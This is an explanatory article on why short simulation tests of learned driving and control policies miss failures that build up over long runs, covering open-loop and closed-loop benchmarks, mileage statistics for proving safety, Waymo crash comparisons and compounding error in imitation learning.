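# Why short tests of driving and control policies miss failures that appear in long runs

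## Learned driving policies and how they are tested

A learned driving policy is a function, usually a neural network, that turns what a vehicle senses into its next action or planned path. Engineers train it on data, most often recordings of people driving, instead of writing driving rules by hand. Many mobile robots and robot arms run on similar policies. Developers test each new version before it goes on the road, mostly in simulation and mostly in short runs of a few seconds, a city block, or a kilometre or two. A policy can pass all of these tests and still leave its lane, hit something or get stuck after hours of driving.

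### How a policy drives

A driving policy runs in a loop. Cameras, sometimes with a laser scanner, capture a picture of the surroundings, the policy computes an output, and the vehicle moves a little. The next picture depends on that movement. At 20 steps a second, the policy makes 72,000 decisions in an hour of driving.

*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) distinguishes two forms of policy output. A policy can output steering, throttle and brake commands directly, or it can output a series of waypoints, which are positions on the road ahead that a simple controller turns into commands. A waypoint policy carries out only the start of each plan. For example, it may plan the next four seconds, drive the first half second, then discard the rest and plan again from the car's new position.

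A car 1.9 m wide in the exact middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.8 m on either side. At 90 km/h, a heading error of one degree moves the car sideways by about 0.44 m every second, so it reaches the line in under two seconds unless the policy corrects it. Errors of that size show up at once. But a steady sideways drift of 1 cm a second would take 80 seconds to use up the same margin. After four seconds it has moved the car by 4 cm, which is well within the wander of a careful human driver.

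### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Most testing happens in a simulator, a program that computes how the car moves, what the other traffic does and what the sensors would pick up. Researchers often use CARLA, an open-source simulator built on a game engine. A run is one uninterrupted stretch of operation, from a start state to a stop or a reset. A reset returns the car, the world and the policy's memory to a chosen start state. The policy's memory is whatever it carries from one step to the next, such as recent camera frames or an estimate of the car's motion.

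In a closed-loop test, the simulator carries out the policy's action and computes the next sensor data from the result. In an open-loop test, the policy receives recorded sensor data and outputs a plan, which a program scores either by its distance from the human driver's path or by checking for collisions and road edges. The plan does not affect the next recorded frame. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* that such a test starts only from places where a human driver put the car, so it never measures whether the policy can recover from its own drift.

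Some driving tests combine simulation with recorded data. *DriveE2E* (2025) sorts tests by who controls the other road users and by where the policy's observations come from. In the DriveE2E benchmark, the test car receives freshly simulated images, but all other road users follow recorded paths, so the car behind will not slow down if the test car brakes where the original driver did not.

*NAVSIM* is an open-loop benchmark in which the policy sees one recorded moment and commits to a four-second plan, with no new input during those four seconds. A program then simulates the scene in a simplified top view and scores the plan for collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, comfort and progress. Version 2, which Cao and colleagues built, adds a second stage with artificial camera views from positions up to 2 m to the left or right of where the human driver ended up. The policy plans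 again from each position, and the views nearest to the end of its first plan count most toward the score. This brings some drift into the test, but only one step of it.

### How far open-loop results predict driving

Open-loop tests require far fewer resources, so it is important to know whether they predict closed-loop performance. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for 15 driving methods and found eight with complete scores on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short routes in CARLA.

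Bench2Drive reports a driving score, which is the percentage of a route that the policy completes, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction, such as a collision, running a red light or leaving the road. A policy that completes 80% of a route, hits one vehicle (a factor of 0.60) and runs one red light (0.70) gets 80 × 0.60 × 0.70, or 33.6.

The two rankings of the eight methods agree closely. Their Spearman correlation, which compares orderings and equals 1 when they match, is 0.90, and only three of the 28 pairs of methods swap places. Plain distance from the human path predicts the driving score far less well. Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.36 between the two over seven methods, although the values in their table give about −0.14. With so few methods, neither figure is enough to justify ranking policies by that distance.

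SafeDrive scores highest of the eight methods on avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but ranks third on NAVSIM overall and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to caution, since Bench2Drive, the closed-loop benchmark, penalises a car that crawls or runs out of time. Among NAVSIM's component scores, progress correlates with the Bench2Drive driving score at 0.83, and collision avoidance at only 0.45. The collision correlation is lower partly because all eight methods score between 97.8 and 99.5 on collision avoidance, so there is little variation between them.

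Another proposed explanation, which the study did not test, is a "snowball effect". A policy that drives slightly too slowly for four seconds loses perhaps 2% on progress. Over a whole route, the same habit can make the car miss a green light, wait through the red, collect penalties for slowness and time out.

Eight methods are a small sample, and they differ in sensors and network size as well as in planning. Rerunning the same model on CARLA can also shift its driving score by about 5 points. The 0.90 figure is of limited use for judging long runs, because it links a four-second test to Bench2Drive's closed-loop test, whose routes average only 150 m.

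In *BridgeSim*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took policies with good open-loop scores and ran them closed-loop in one set of scenes for 4, 8, 12 and 16 seconds. The open-loop scores predicted closed-loop performance while the run was no longer than the four-second plan, but rapidly lost their predictive value in longer runs. The correlation seems to rest on only about five policies, so exactly how it changes with run length deserves little weight. DiffusionDriveV2, a version of the planner DiffusionDrive with extra training on an open-loop reward, beats the original on NAVSIM. In eight-second closed-loop runs, however, it scores 29.8 against the original's 43.3 on BridgeSim's own scale, where the human driver scores 91.1. Both policies learned from real camera images, so BridgeSim's artificially rendered scenes account for some of their gap to the human driver, but the policies' order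 reversed even though both had this handicap.

Studies with larger samples give mixed results. Cao and colleagues compared the open-loop scores of 83 planners with their scores in eight-second closed-loop runs in nuPlan, a simulator that draws on recorded traffic. A single open-loop stage accounted for about 70% of the variation in closed-loop scores, and their two-stage version for 80%. Aich and colleagues tested 82 variants of one driving model on routes of about 1.5 km. Two earlier open-loop measures, both meant to predict success on the road, had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 with the driving score. The two studies used different planners, measures and simulators, so comparing their figures can't show whether open-loop tests become less predictive as distance increases. Only Zhao and colleagues varied the distance while keeping those other factors fixed.

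*Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports nearly the same open-loop prediction error for three policies. When one of them, UniAD, drives in closed loop, small early errors likely take the car into situations unlike its training data, and its prediction error grows the further ahead it predicts. Planning more often does not necessarily solve this problem.

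### How long the tests are

A test must therefore be closed-loop to reveal errors that compound, but that doesn't determine how long it should run, and benchmarks differ in length by a factor of several hundred. The CARLA route lengths below come from *PlanT 2.0* (2025), except the range for Longest6 v2, which comes from *CLEAR* (2026). The times assume a steady 30 km/h.

| Test | Runs | Length of one run | Time for one run | Time for all runs |
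|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM v2, public test set | 5,912 plans | 4 seconds | 4 seconds | 6.6 hours |
| Bench2Drive | 220 | 150 m on average | 18 seconds | 1.1 hours |
| Longest6 v2 | 36 | 1–2 km | 2–4 minutes | 1.8 hours |
| CARLA 2.0 validation routes | 20 | 12.4 km on average | 25 minutes | 8.3 hours |
| A two-hour drive, for scale | 1 | 60 km | 2 hours | 2 hours |

"Long" is relative in this field. *BLUE* (2026) presents Longest6 v2, whose routes take about three minutes each, as a test of longer driving in which early errors can propagate and compound.

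The last column gives each test's exposure, meaning the amount of operation in which a failure could have occurred. Exposure is usually measured in hours or kilometres, but it can also be counted in encounters with a given situation. A test can have high exposure even if each run is short. NAVSIM has more hours than Bench2Drive and Longest6 v2 together, but none of its plans is longer than four seconds. Its hours also overlap heavily, since most of the plans start from artificial variants of the same few hundred moments. The first public CARLA leaderboard also spread its driving over many short runs. According to *TransFuser* (2022), a single evaluation took over 100 hours, yet its 100 routes averaged 1.7 km. That makes about 170 km of driving in all, so most of the 100 hours must have gone into computing.

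The failure rate, λ, is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure, so three expected failures in 6,000 km give λ = 0.0005 per kilometre. The hazard is the failure rate at a given moment of a run. If the hazard is constant throughout a run, a hundred runs of 1 km are as informative as one run of 100 km. If it rises during the run, the hundred short runs test only the first kilometre, where the hazard is lowest.

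Development teams commonly test each new version of a policy on a nominal suite, a fixed set of short runs under ordinary conditions. An endurance run is far longer, lasting hours or covering hundreds of kilometres without a reset.

### What decides whether a test shows a failure

A policy may have a fault that will eventually cause a failure on the road. Whether a test reveals that fault depends on the total amount of driving, how long the policy runs without interruption, and the test's content and criteria.

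A trigger is a situation in which the policy has a substantial chance of failing. When the trigger is rare, the chance that a test exposes the failure depends on the total distance driven. Suppose the policy does not brake for a mattress on the road, and a car meets one every 200,000 km. At that rate, the 248 km of the CARLA validation routes would almost certainly contain no mattress, whether the testers drive them as twenty runs or as one.

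To reveal a fault that builds up over time, a test must run long enough without a reset. If a policy leaves every motorway bend 2 cm nearer to the line than it entered, a car with 0.8 m of margin touches the line at the fortieth bend. On a route with ten bends, the car finishes only 20 cm off centre, so the policy passes, and the reset then returns the car to the middle of the lane. Repeating such routes would never reveal the fault, even over a total of a million kilometres.

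A test can miss a fault that is neither rare nor slow to appear if its routes never trigger the fault or its criteria don't count it as a failure. For example, a policy might stop behind a double-parked delivery van and never pull round it. If the test routes include no such van, neither more driving nor longer runs will reveal the fault. If the routes do include one but the test counts only collisions, the policy will still pass because the stopped car doesn't hit anything.

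## How much driving it takes to see a rare failure

Suppose a policy is equally likely to fail at any moment, however long it has been running. Its failure rate λ is then constant, and the chance that a test reveals the failure depends only on the total amount of driving. Most published estimates of how far a self-driving car must drive to prove its safety assume a constant rate.

### What a clean test proves

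To find the chance of driving T hours without a failure, divide the T hours into n short slices. The policy fails in any one slice with probability λT/n, so it gets through all of them with probability (1 − λT/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches

P(no failure in T) = exp(−λT)

A policy that fails once in 10 hours on average (λ = 0.1 per hour) has a 97% chance of passing a nominal suite of twenty one-minute runs, because the suite contains only a third of an hour of driving and exp(−0.1 × 1/3) is 0.967. The policy would still have a 72% chance of passing ten such suites, each with fresh routes and traffic.

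A ten-hour test would be as long as the average gap between failures, but it would still have a 37% chance of recording none, because exp(−1) is 0.37. For a 95% chance of at least one failure, exp(−λT) must fall to 0.05, so λT must be about 3. For this policy, that means 30 hours of testing, or ninety times the length of the suite.

The same equation gives an upper bound on an unknown failure rate. If a test of T hours ends without a failure, the 95% upper bound is 3/T failures an hour, because a policy with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of finishing without one. For twenty one-minute runs without a failure, the bound is 9 failures an hour. Completing the CARLA 2.0 validation routes without a failure, which takes about 8.3 hours at 30 km/h, would rule out only policies that fail more than once every 2.8 hours.

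The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 if the test produces one failure and 6.3 if it produces two. A team that sees one failure therefore needs 47 hours of driving, instead of 30, to show a rate below 0.1 failures per hour.

As long as the hazard stays constant during a run, it makes no difference how the team divides up the hours. The chance that n runs of t hours each are all clean is exp(−λt) multiplied by itself n times, or exp(−λnt), which is also the chance that a single run of nt hours is clean. So 1,800 one-minute runs are as likely to reveal a failure as one 30-hour run, and the team can run them in parallel.

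### How far a car must drive to show that it rarely kills

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the research organisation RAND, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to go without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe as American drivers, whose rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The distance is 275 million miles (about 440 million km), which follows from the 3/T bound with miles in place of hours. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover it.

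Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for vehicle components. Using that level would cut the required distance to about 64 million miles, but a car exactly as deadly as a human driver would pass the test half the time.

Testing for less serious events takes far less driving because they happen more often. American drivers had 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. To show that it matches those rates, the 100-car fleet would have to drive about 3.9 million miles without an injury, which would take nine weeks, and about 1.6 million miles without a crash, which would take four weeks.

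All these distances assume that the cars have no failures. To estimate a failure rate rather than just bound it, testers have to observe many failures. A count of x failures varies by chance by about √x, so the relative error of the estimate shrinks only as 1/√x. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the rate to within 20% at 95% confidence requires (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the fleet of 100 cars.

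Proving a modest improvement is nearly as hard. Suppose a fleet's true death rate is 20% below the human rate. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would have about 55 deaths and the fleet about 44, a difference barely large enough to rule out chance at 95% confidence.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) reaches a similar conclusion from a short lemma. If a failure has a small probability p in each independent sample, a test of 1/p samples shows no failures with probability at least exp(−2), or 14%. A clean result can't distinguish a car that sometimes crashes from one that never does. The actual probability of a clean result is higher than this bound, between 35% and 37% for any p below 0.1.

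Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours, which at 30 miles an hour means that a car has to drive more than 30 million miles. This is about a ninth of Kalra and Paddock's figure, because the assumed human death rate is about three times higher and the distance is 1/p, where p is the death rate per mile, while 95% confidence requires 3/p. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors also argue that society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer than people, which raises their figure to 30 billion miles. They work for Mobileye, a supplier of driving systems, and use these numbers to argue for their own alternative, a set of formal driving rules that engineers can check directly whether a car follows, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on whether that alternative works.

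In 1993 Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, argued that testing alone can't establish the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs. To show that a system fails at most once per billion hours, the 3/T bound requires 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on a single machine.

### What prior evidence buys

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only evidence from the test drive. Developers usually have other evidence too, such as simulation results or a simple, verified backup system that stops the car when the learned policy goes wrong. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) calculates how much such evidence can reduce the amount of test driving needed.

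Their method is Bayesian. It assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates before the test, called a prior, and updates them with the test results to get a probability that the car is safe enough. The classical 95% bound doesn't give that probability, because it only describes how often an unsafe car would pass.

A full prior is hard to justify, and when a test produces few failures or none, the result depends heavily on what the assessor assumed. Zhao and his co-authors therefore ask the assessor only for a confidence θ that the failure rate is at or below some design goal ε, and for a lower limit on the failure rate that no car could beat. The method then uses the prior least favourable to the car among all those that fit these two statements.

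In the main example, the goal is to show that the car's death rate is no higher than the human rate p, which is 1.09 per 100 million miles. The design goal ε is a hundred times lower. If no deaths occur in the test, the least favourable prior allows only two possibilities. The car either exactly meets the design goal, which has prior probability θ, or is very slightly worse than a human driver. Each mile without a death raises the odds that the car meets the goal, and after n such miles those odds have grown by a factor of exp((p − ε)n). A confidence of 95% requires odds of 19 to 1.

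An assessor who starts 90% confident has odds of 9 to 1 and needs 69 million clean miles to reach 19 to 1, or 95% confidence. An assessor who starts at 10% needs 476 million miles, and one who starts at 50% needs 273 million, almost exactly the classical figure of 275 million.

The reduction in required driving comes entirely from the assessor's confidence, before any road test, that the car is already a hundred times safer than a human driver. If that confidence starts at 95%, the formula requires no driving. Zhao and colleagues suggest backup systems that don't use machine learning as one source of such confidence, since engineers can verify them with conventional methods. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has yet shown how to justify prior confidence strong enough for the safety levels now expected of self-driving cars.

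A death during the test greatly increases the distance this method requires. For the same claim and the same 90% starting confidence, the formula gives about 1.56 billion miles after one death, 22 times the distance required with no deaths. The classical requirement rises only from 275 million to 435 million miles. The increase is so large because a death changes the least favourable prior. Under the new prior, a good car is almost perfect, with a death rate at the floor of 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. A death in such a car is practically impossible, so a single death is very strong evidence that the car is bad.

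Much of this penalty depends on the floor, an illustrative value in the paper. Raising it to 10⁻¹¹ would cut the miles required after one death to about 710 million. An assessor who wants to count prior evidence would therefore have to justify the floor as carefully as the 90%.

The method is easier to use for less extreme targets. The paper also considers vehicles that inspect offshore rigs, where the claim might be fewer than one failure in 1,000 miles. With 90% confidence in a goal ten times stricter, fewer than 1,000 miles without a failure are enough, while the classical method requires about 3,000. A policy that fails once in 10 hours of driving is in this range, so testing it directly is practical.

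### Driving that adds little exposure

The formulas assume that each hour is an independent chance to fail, which is not true of hours that share the same conditions. Suppose a policy fails once an hour in dense fog and never otherwise, and one day in ten is foggy. Its average failure rate is 0.1 per hour, so the formulas give a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 30 hours of testing. If the team drives one hour on each of 30 days, the chance is 14%. If it sends out 30 cars for an hour each on the same day, the chance is 90%, because nine days out of ten have no fog.

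Repeating a scenario in a simulator can add even less. In a deterministic simulator, the same start state and the same policy always produce the same run, so a hundred repetitions provide as much exposure as one. Some simulators that are supposed to be deterministic are not. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) cut the 25 scenarios of a CARLA benchmark into 128 shorter ones and ran each ten times with an unchanged driving model. In CARLA, 31.3% of the scenarios were potentially flaky, meaning that the number of infractions of any kind differed between the ten runs. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, none of the scenarios they tested were.

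In one CARLA scenario, the test car met a red car at a four-way stop. In some repetitions it crossed safely, in others it drove into the red car, and in others the two cars blocked each other. Osikowicz and his co-authors attribute such differences to the simulator, because they had fixed the driving model's weights and could control its randomness. In earlier measurements, vehicle paths in CARLA varied by centimetres between identical runs because of its game engine.

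The 31.3% of scenarios counted as flaky can include some in which the car fails every time, because a scenario with one red-light violation in some runs and two in others also counts. The share that switches between pass and fail may therefore be smaller. But ten repetitions can also miss flaky scenarios, since an outcome that occurs in 5% of runs has a 60% chance of never appearing in ten.

Repeated runs in CARLA add some exposure, but only to small accidental variations of the same scene, not to new roads, weather or traffic. In a deterministic simulator, extra runs add none unless the team varies the start positions, the other road users or the random seed.

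Software updates cause a different problem, since miles driven with an old version may not apply to the new one. Suppose the 100-car fleet gets an update every month. It drives about 1.8 million miles between updates, and a month without a death gives an upper bound on that version's death rate of about 164 per 100 million miles, which is still 150 times the human rate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues insist that the count must restart after a change to even a single line of the planning code, because nobody can know whether the change introduced a new fault.

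Restarting the mileage count whenever the driving policy changes is cautious, but it makes a large mileage nearly impossible to accumulate before release. Zhao and colleagues describe carrying miles over as a reasonable first approximation when an unchanged backup system prevents most accidents, because the car's overall failure rate may then stay roughly constant while the learned policy changes. But a new policy can also get into dangerous situations that the backup system wasn't built for.

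They also tried to model improvement directly, using 528 disengagements from 51 months of Waymo's road tests. A disengagement occurs when control passes from the car to its human safety driver. Their best estimate for the latest software was a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. Such forecasts are useful for planning tests, but the researchers reject them as proof of safety because a forecast doesn't change until the next failure, even if the latest update has made the car much worse.

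The failure rate also depends on where the car drives. Suppose a policy fails once in a million miles on empty roads and once in 10,000 miles in dense traffic. If 99% of the test miles are on empty roads, the policy will fail about once in 500,000 miles during the test. In a city where half the miles are in dense traffic, it will fail about once in 20,000 miles. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors warn that a company could inflate its mileage with "low value" miles like those on empty roads.

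### What a large fleet can measure

A commercial fleet can cover distances that no test programme could. Waymo has carried the public in driverless taxis since 2020. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in the same four urban areas from 2021 to 2024, excluding interstates and freeways. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars were in 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police, or 1.28 per million miles. At the human rate of 4.06 per million miles, they would have had 203 crashes over the same distance.

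A count of 64 has a standard deviation of about √64, or 8, so the 95% interval extends roughly 16 either side. The exact calculation, which assumes a constant crash rate, gives 49 to 82 crashes, or 0.99 to 1.64 per million miles. The table applies the same calculation to each city.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Crashes | Crashes per million miles | 95% interval | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
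| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 0.75–1.56 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 1.01–2.30 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 0.43–2.53 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 0.56 | 2 | 3.60 | 0.44–13.0 | 3.48 |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 0.99–1.64 | 4.06 |

In Los Angeles, 5 million miles were enough to show a clear difference between the crash rates of Waymo and human drivers, because the difference is large. In San Francisco, three times that distance was barely enough to tell them apart. Austin's two crashes are compatible with a rate as low as one eighth of the human rate or as high as nearly four times it.

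These intervals account only for chance. The comparison also depends on judgement, because companies had to report trivial incidents that human drivers usually don't. Teoh and his co-authors read the description of each incident and decided whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of 372 incidents with driverless Waymo cars, they counted 64 and excluded 308. Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if they had wrongly excluded about 139 of the 308. That many errors seems unlikely, especially since they counted all the doubtful cases against Waymo.

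Other differences are harder to quantify. The human figures cover whole urban areas, while Waymo served only parts of them, and nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo is the only company that publishes enough mileage for such a comparison. IIHS president David Harkey, in the institute's public summary *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), calls current data collection inadequate for continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

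The same 50 million miles are too few to show much about deaths. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the period, but at the human drivers' rate in this study, about 2.2 per 100 million miles, only 1.1 would be expected. A fleet with that same rate would have had a 33% chance of having no fatal crashes.

The distance has since grown more than fivefold. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, including 21 million in Austin. Its rate of crashes with any reported injury is 0.67 per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers on Waymo's adjusted benchmark. In Austin the rates are 0.52 and 3.25, or about 11 crashes where human drivers would have had 68. The Austin sample is no longer too small, though this measure is narrower than the one IIHS used and Waymo made the comparison itself.

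In an earlier analysis, *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found a rate of 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over the first 7.14 million miles. That rate corresponds to only about three crashes, so its 95% interval is wide, from roughly 0.1 to 1.2. The later rate of 0.67 is well inside that interval, so the rise doesn't show that safety declined.

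Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than the benchmark, or about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. If the benchmark is right, the reduction is at least 85% even allowing for chance. Waymo's total distance is now almost equal to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their calculation was for a car with a constant failure rate and no deaths. Waymo's miles come from several years of changing software, and its crash category combines deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't show whether any of the crashes were fatal. The roads and vehicles are changing too. In the summer of 2026, Waymo was preparing for driverless testing on Dallas freeways and driverless operation in four more cities, and had begun trials of a new vehicle with a specialist on board.

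## Failures that build up during an uninterrupted run

Splitting a long test into short runs is harmless only if the failure rate is constant. When the rate depends on what has happened since the last reset, short runs miss failures because each reset erases the history that would have caused them.

If the hazard starts at zero after each reset and rises linearly with time, the expected number of failures in a run grows with the square of its length. Sixty one-minute runs would therefore produce, on average, a sixtieth as many failures as one hour-long run, although both total an hour of driving.

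### A car that wanders in its lane

A car 1.7 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.9 m to spare on either side. In a simple model of lane keeping, its offset x from the middle changes 20 times a second:

x(t+1) = a · x(t) + noise

The noise is a random sideways nudge with a standard deviation of 5 mm, from wind, bumps and small steering errors. The number a is the share of the offset that remains one step later. A policy with a = 0.99 removes 1% of the offset at every step, which halves it in about 3.4 seconds. With a = 1, the policy keeps the car parallel to the lane but never steers it back to the middle. With a = 1.01, it steers the car slightly away from the middle.

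Each step multiplies the variance of the offset by a² and then adds 25 mm². With a = 0.99, the variance levels off at 25/(1 − 0.99²), or 1,256 mm², a standard deviation of about 35 mm. With a = 1, the variance grows by 25 mm² at every step, so the standard deviation after n steps is 5√n mm.

| Policy | Spread after 4 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.99 | 32 mm | 35 mm | 35 mm |
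| a = 1 | 45 mm | 173 mm | 1.34 m |
| a = 1.01 | 70 mm | out of the lane | out of the lane |

After four seconds, all three cars are usually within a few centimetres of the middle of the lane. The a = 1.01 policy's failure becomes visible soon afterwards, because its spread reaches the 0.9 m margin in about 16 seconds. The car with the a = 0.99 policy would have to stray by 25 standard deviations to touch the line, so in practice it never does.

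The a = 1 policy takes 27 minutes on average to reach the line, and has a 92% chance of reaching it within an hour. If the team splits that hour into sixty one-minute runs and puts the car back in the middle before each, the chance that any of them reaches the line is about 1 in 40,000. For a 92% chance, the team would need about six million one-minute runs, or nearly 12 years of driving.

A steady bias moves the car off centre faster than noise does. If the a = 1 policy also moves the car 1 mm to the right at every step, the car crosses the margin after 900 steps, or 45 seconds. Under the a = 0.99 policy, the same bias pushes the car no more than 100 mm off centre, because at that distance the 1% correction cancels it. After four seconds the two cars are 80 mm and 55 mm off centre, and they would get the same score on a test that counts collisions and lane departures.

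A learned policy is unlikely to have the same a everywhere. Human drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so their recordings contain many small corrections and few large ones. The policy may behave as if a were 0.99 within 30 cm of the middle and 1.01 further out. It would then drive well until a gust or a swerve pushed the car more than 30 cm from the middle.

### How one mistake leads to the next

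Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert, usually a human driver. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, treats every recorded moment as a separate example of what the expert saw and did. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a policy trained this way to steer a car in a video game. The policy predicted the human's steering well, even on recordings held back from training, but it left the track three or four times a lap, and more training data didn't help.

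Bagnell explains this as a cascade of errors. Sooner or later the policy steers differently from the human, and the car moves away from the middle of the road. The next image is unlike most of the training images, so another error is more likely, and that error takes the car further from the middle.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much worse than the expert a policy can do as runs get longer. In their analysis, a run has T steps, and each step gets a penalty between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). The average chance per step that the policy acts differently from the expert, measured on the expert's own drives, is ε. Until its first mistake, the policy passes through the same states as the expert, so ε applies, and the chance of at least one mistake in T steps is at most Tε. After a mistake, the car may be in a state that the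 training data never covered. Nothing limits the policy's errors there, so in the worst case every remaining step gets a penalty of 1, for a total of at most T. Multiplying this total by the chance of a mistake gives an expected extra penalty of at most T²ε.

If a policy takes 20 steps a second and errs once in 100,000 steps, or once in 83 minutes, the bound allows 14 bad steps in a one-minute run, which is less than a second of bad driving. For an hour-long run, which is 60 times longer, the bound is 3,600 times higher and allows 51,840 bad steps, or 43 minutes of bad driving.

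Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the extra cost does grow quadratically in some problems, but they give a condition under which it grows only linearly. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is then at most uTε, provided that ε is measured in the states the policy itself reaches. If the expert can always repair a mistake within two seconds, u is 40 steps, and the same error rate gives at most 29 bad steps in an hour, or about a second and a half.

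Their training method, DAgger, aims for a low error rate in those states. The learned policy drives while the expert gives the right action for each situation, and the next round of training includes these corrections. In the racing game, DAgger reduced failures to nearly zero per lap with no more expert examples than behaviour cloning used.

Bagnell adds that T in the quadratic bound should be the length of time a mistake can keep having effects, which may be much shorter than the run. In the lane model with a = 0.99, a nudge has mostly faded after ten or fifteen seconds, so an hour of driving resembles a few hundred separate short runs. If a = 1, nudges never fade, so every nudge since the last reset still affects the car.

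A run also has to continue long enough after a mistake for the consequences to appear. Suppose a policy makes a bad steering decision about once an hour, at random, and the car then takes 30 seconds to leave its lane. Twenty-second runs would never show a lane departure. One-minute runs would show half of the departures, because the other half of the bad decisions would come in the last 30 seconds. Ten-minute runs would show 95%.

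### Whether longer runs must be worse

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that the effect of run length can disappear. They analyse behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, a common training objective that favours policies under which the expert's recorded actions are most probable. They measure reward instead of cost. If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, then with probability at least 1 − δ the policy's expected total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

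8R · log(2N/δ) / n

Here n is the number of recorded drives, N is the number of candidate policies to choose from in training, and R is the highest total reward a run can earn. The formula doesn't contain the length of the run. With a million candidates, 1,000 recorded drives and δ = 5%, the shortfall is at most 14% of R.

The proof is based on how many runs contain a mistake, whereas Ross and Bagnell counted mistakes per step. The policy and the expert go through the same states until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree at some point in a run is the same whichever of them is driving. Recordings of the expert are therefore enough to bound that chance. A run with a disagreement can lose at most R.

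This result requires one of the candidate policies to match the expert exactly, an assumption that Bagnell calls far too strict in general. A human driver may react to a sound or a remembered road sign, and no policy that sees only camera images can copy that. The total reward must also have a ceiling, R, that doesn't rise with the length of the run, as when the only reward is a single point for arriving safely. If every step can earn a point, R equals the number of steps, and the shortfall grows in proportion to run length, which is still slower than growing with its square. The policy must also use the same network weights at every step, as nearly all driving policies do.

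The recorded drives must also be as long as the runs that the guarantee covers. A thousand 20-second clips support a claim only about 20-second runs, even if the policy later drives for hours.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training policies on tasks of different lengths, using a simulated two-legged walker and an Atari game. The walker's relative shortfall did not depend on the length of the task, and the game policy's shortfall shrank slightly as the task got longer. The experts in these tests were themselves trained policies, which a network can probably copy more closely than it can copy a person. Human drivers also don't always act the same way in the same situation. Foster and colleagues show that when experts act partly at random and every step earns reward, the number of recordings needed can again grow with the square of the run length.

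Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, object that both analyses rely on matching the expert's actions exactly. A policy that outputs a steering angle, unlike one that chooses between "left" and "right", will almost never do that. It therefore makes a "mistake" at nearly every step, and both guarantees become uninformative.

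They then prove that small errors in continuous actions can grow exponentially even when the physical system is stable, meaning that the effects of a disturbance die away on their own. The expert in their setting acts smoothly and predictably and also keeps the system stable. The learner has only recordings and doesn't know how the system responds to actions. If training produces a smooth policy without memory, whose randomness (if any) is the same in every state, then there is some system on which its error after T steps is at least a constant times 1.05^T times the error achievable on the expert's data, until it reaches a ceiling. At 20 steps a second, this bound doubles about every 0.7 seconds, but that rate comes from their constructed example and is not an estimate for cars.

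The proof uses two systems that can't be distinguished using the expert's recordings. Each system has two directions of movement, and the recordings near the resting point show only one of them. Copying the expert in that direction cancels a coupling between the two directions, and in one of the systems this coupling kept the other direction stable. Let k be the policy's response in the direction missing from the recordings. For one setting of the example, each step multiplies the offset in that direction by 1.2 + k in the first system and by −0.95 + k in the second. The offset shrinks in the first system only if k is below −0.2 and in the second only if k is above −0.05, so no value of k makes it shrink in both.

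Simchowitz and colleagues also ran policies on their example. As ordinary behaviour cloning trained, its error on held-back recordings fell, but its error when running rose. Random actions did better than every learned policy that chose one action at a time, because the system settles by itself unless something keeps pushing it the wrong way. Policies that committed to four or eight actions at once, a technique called action chunking, avoided the exponential growth.

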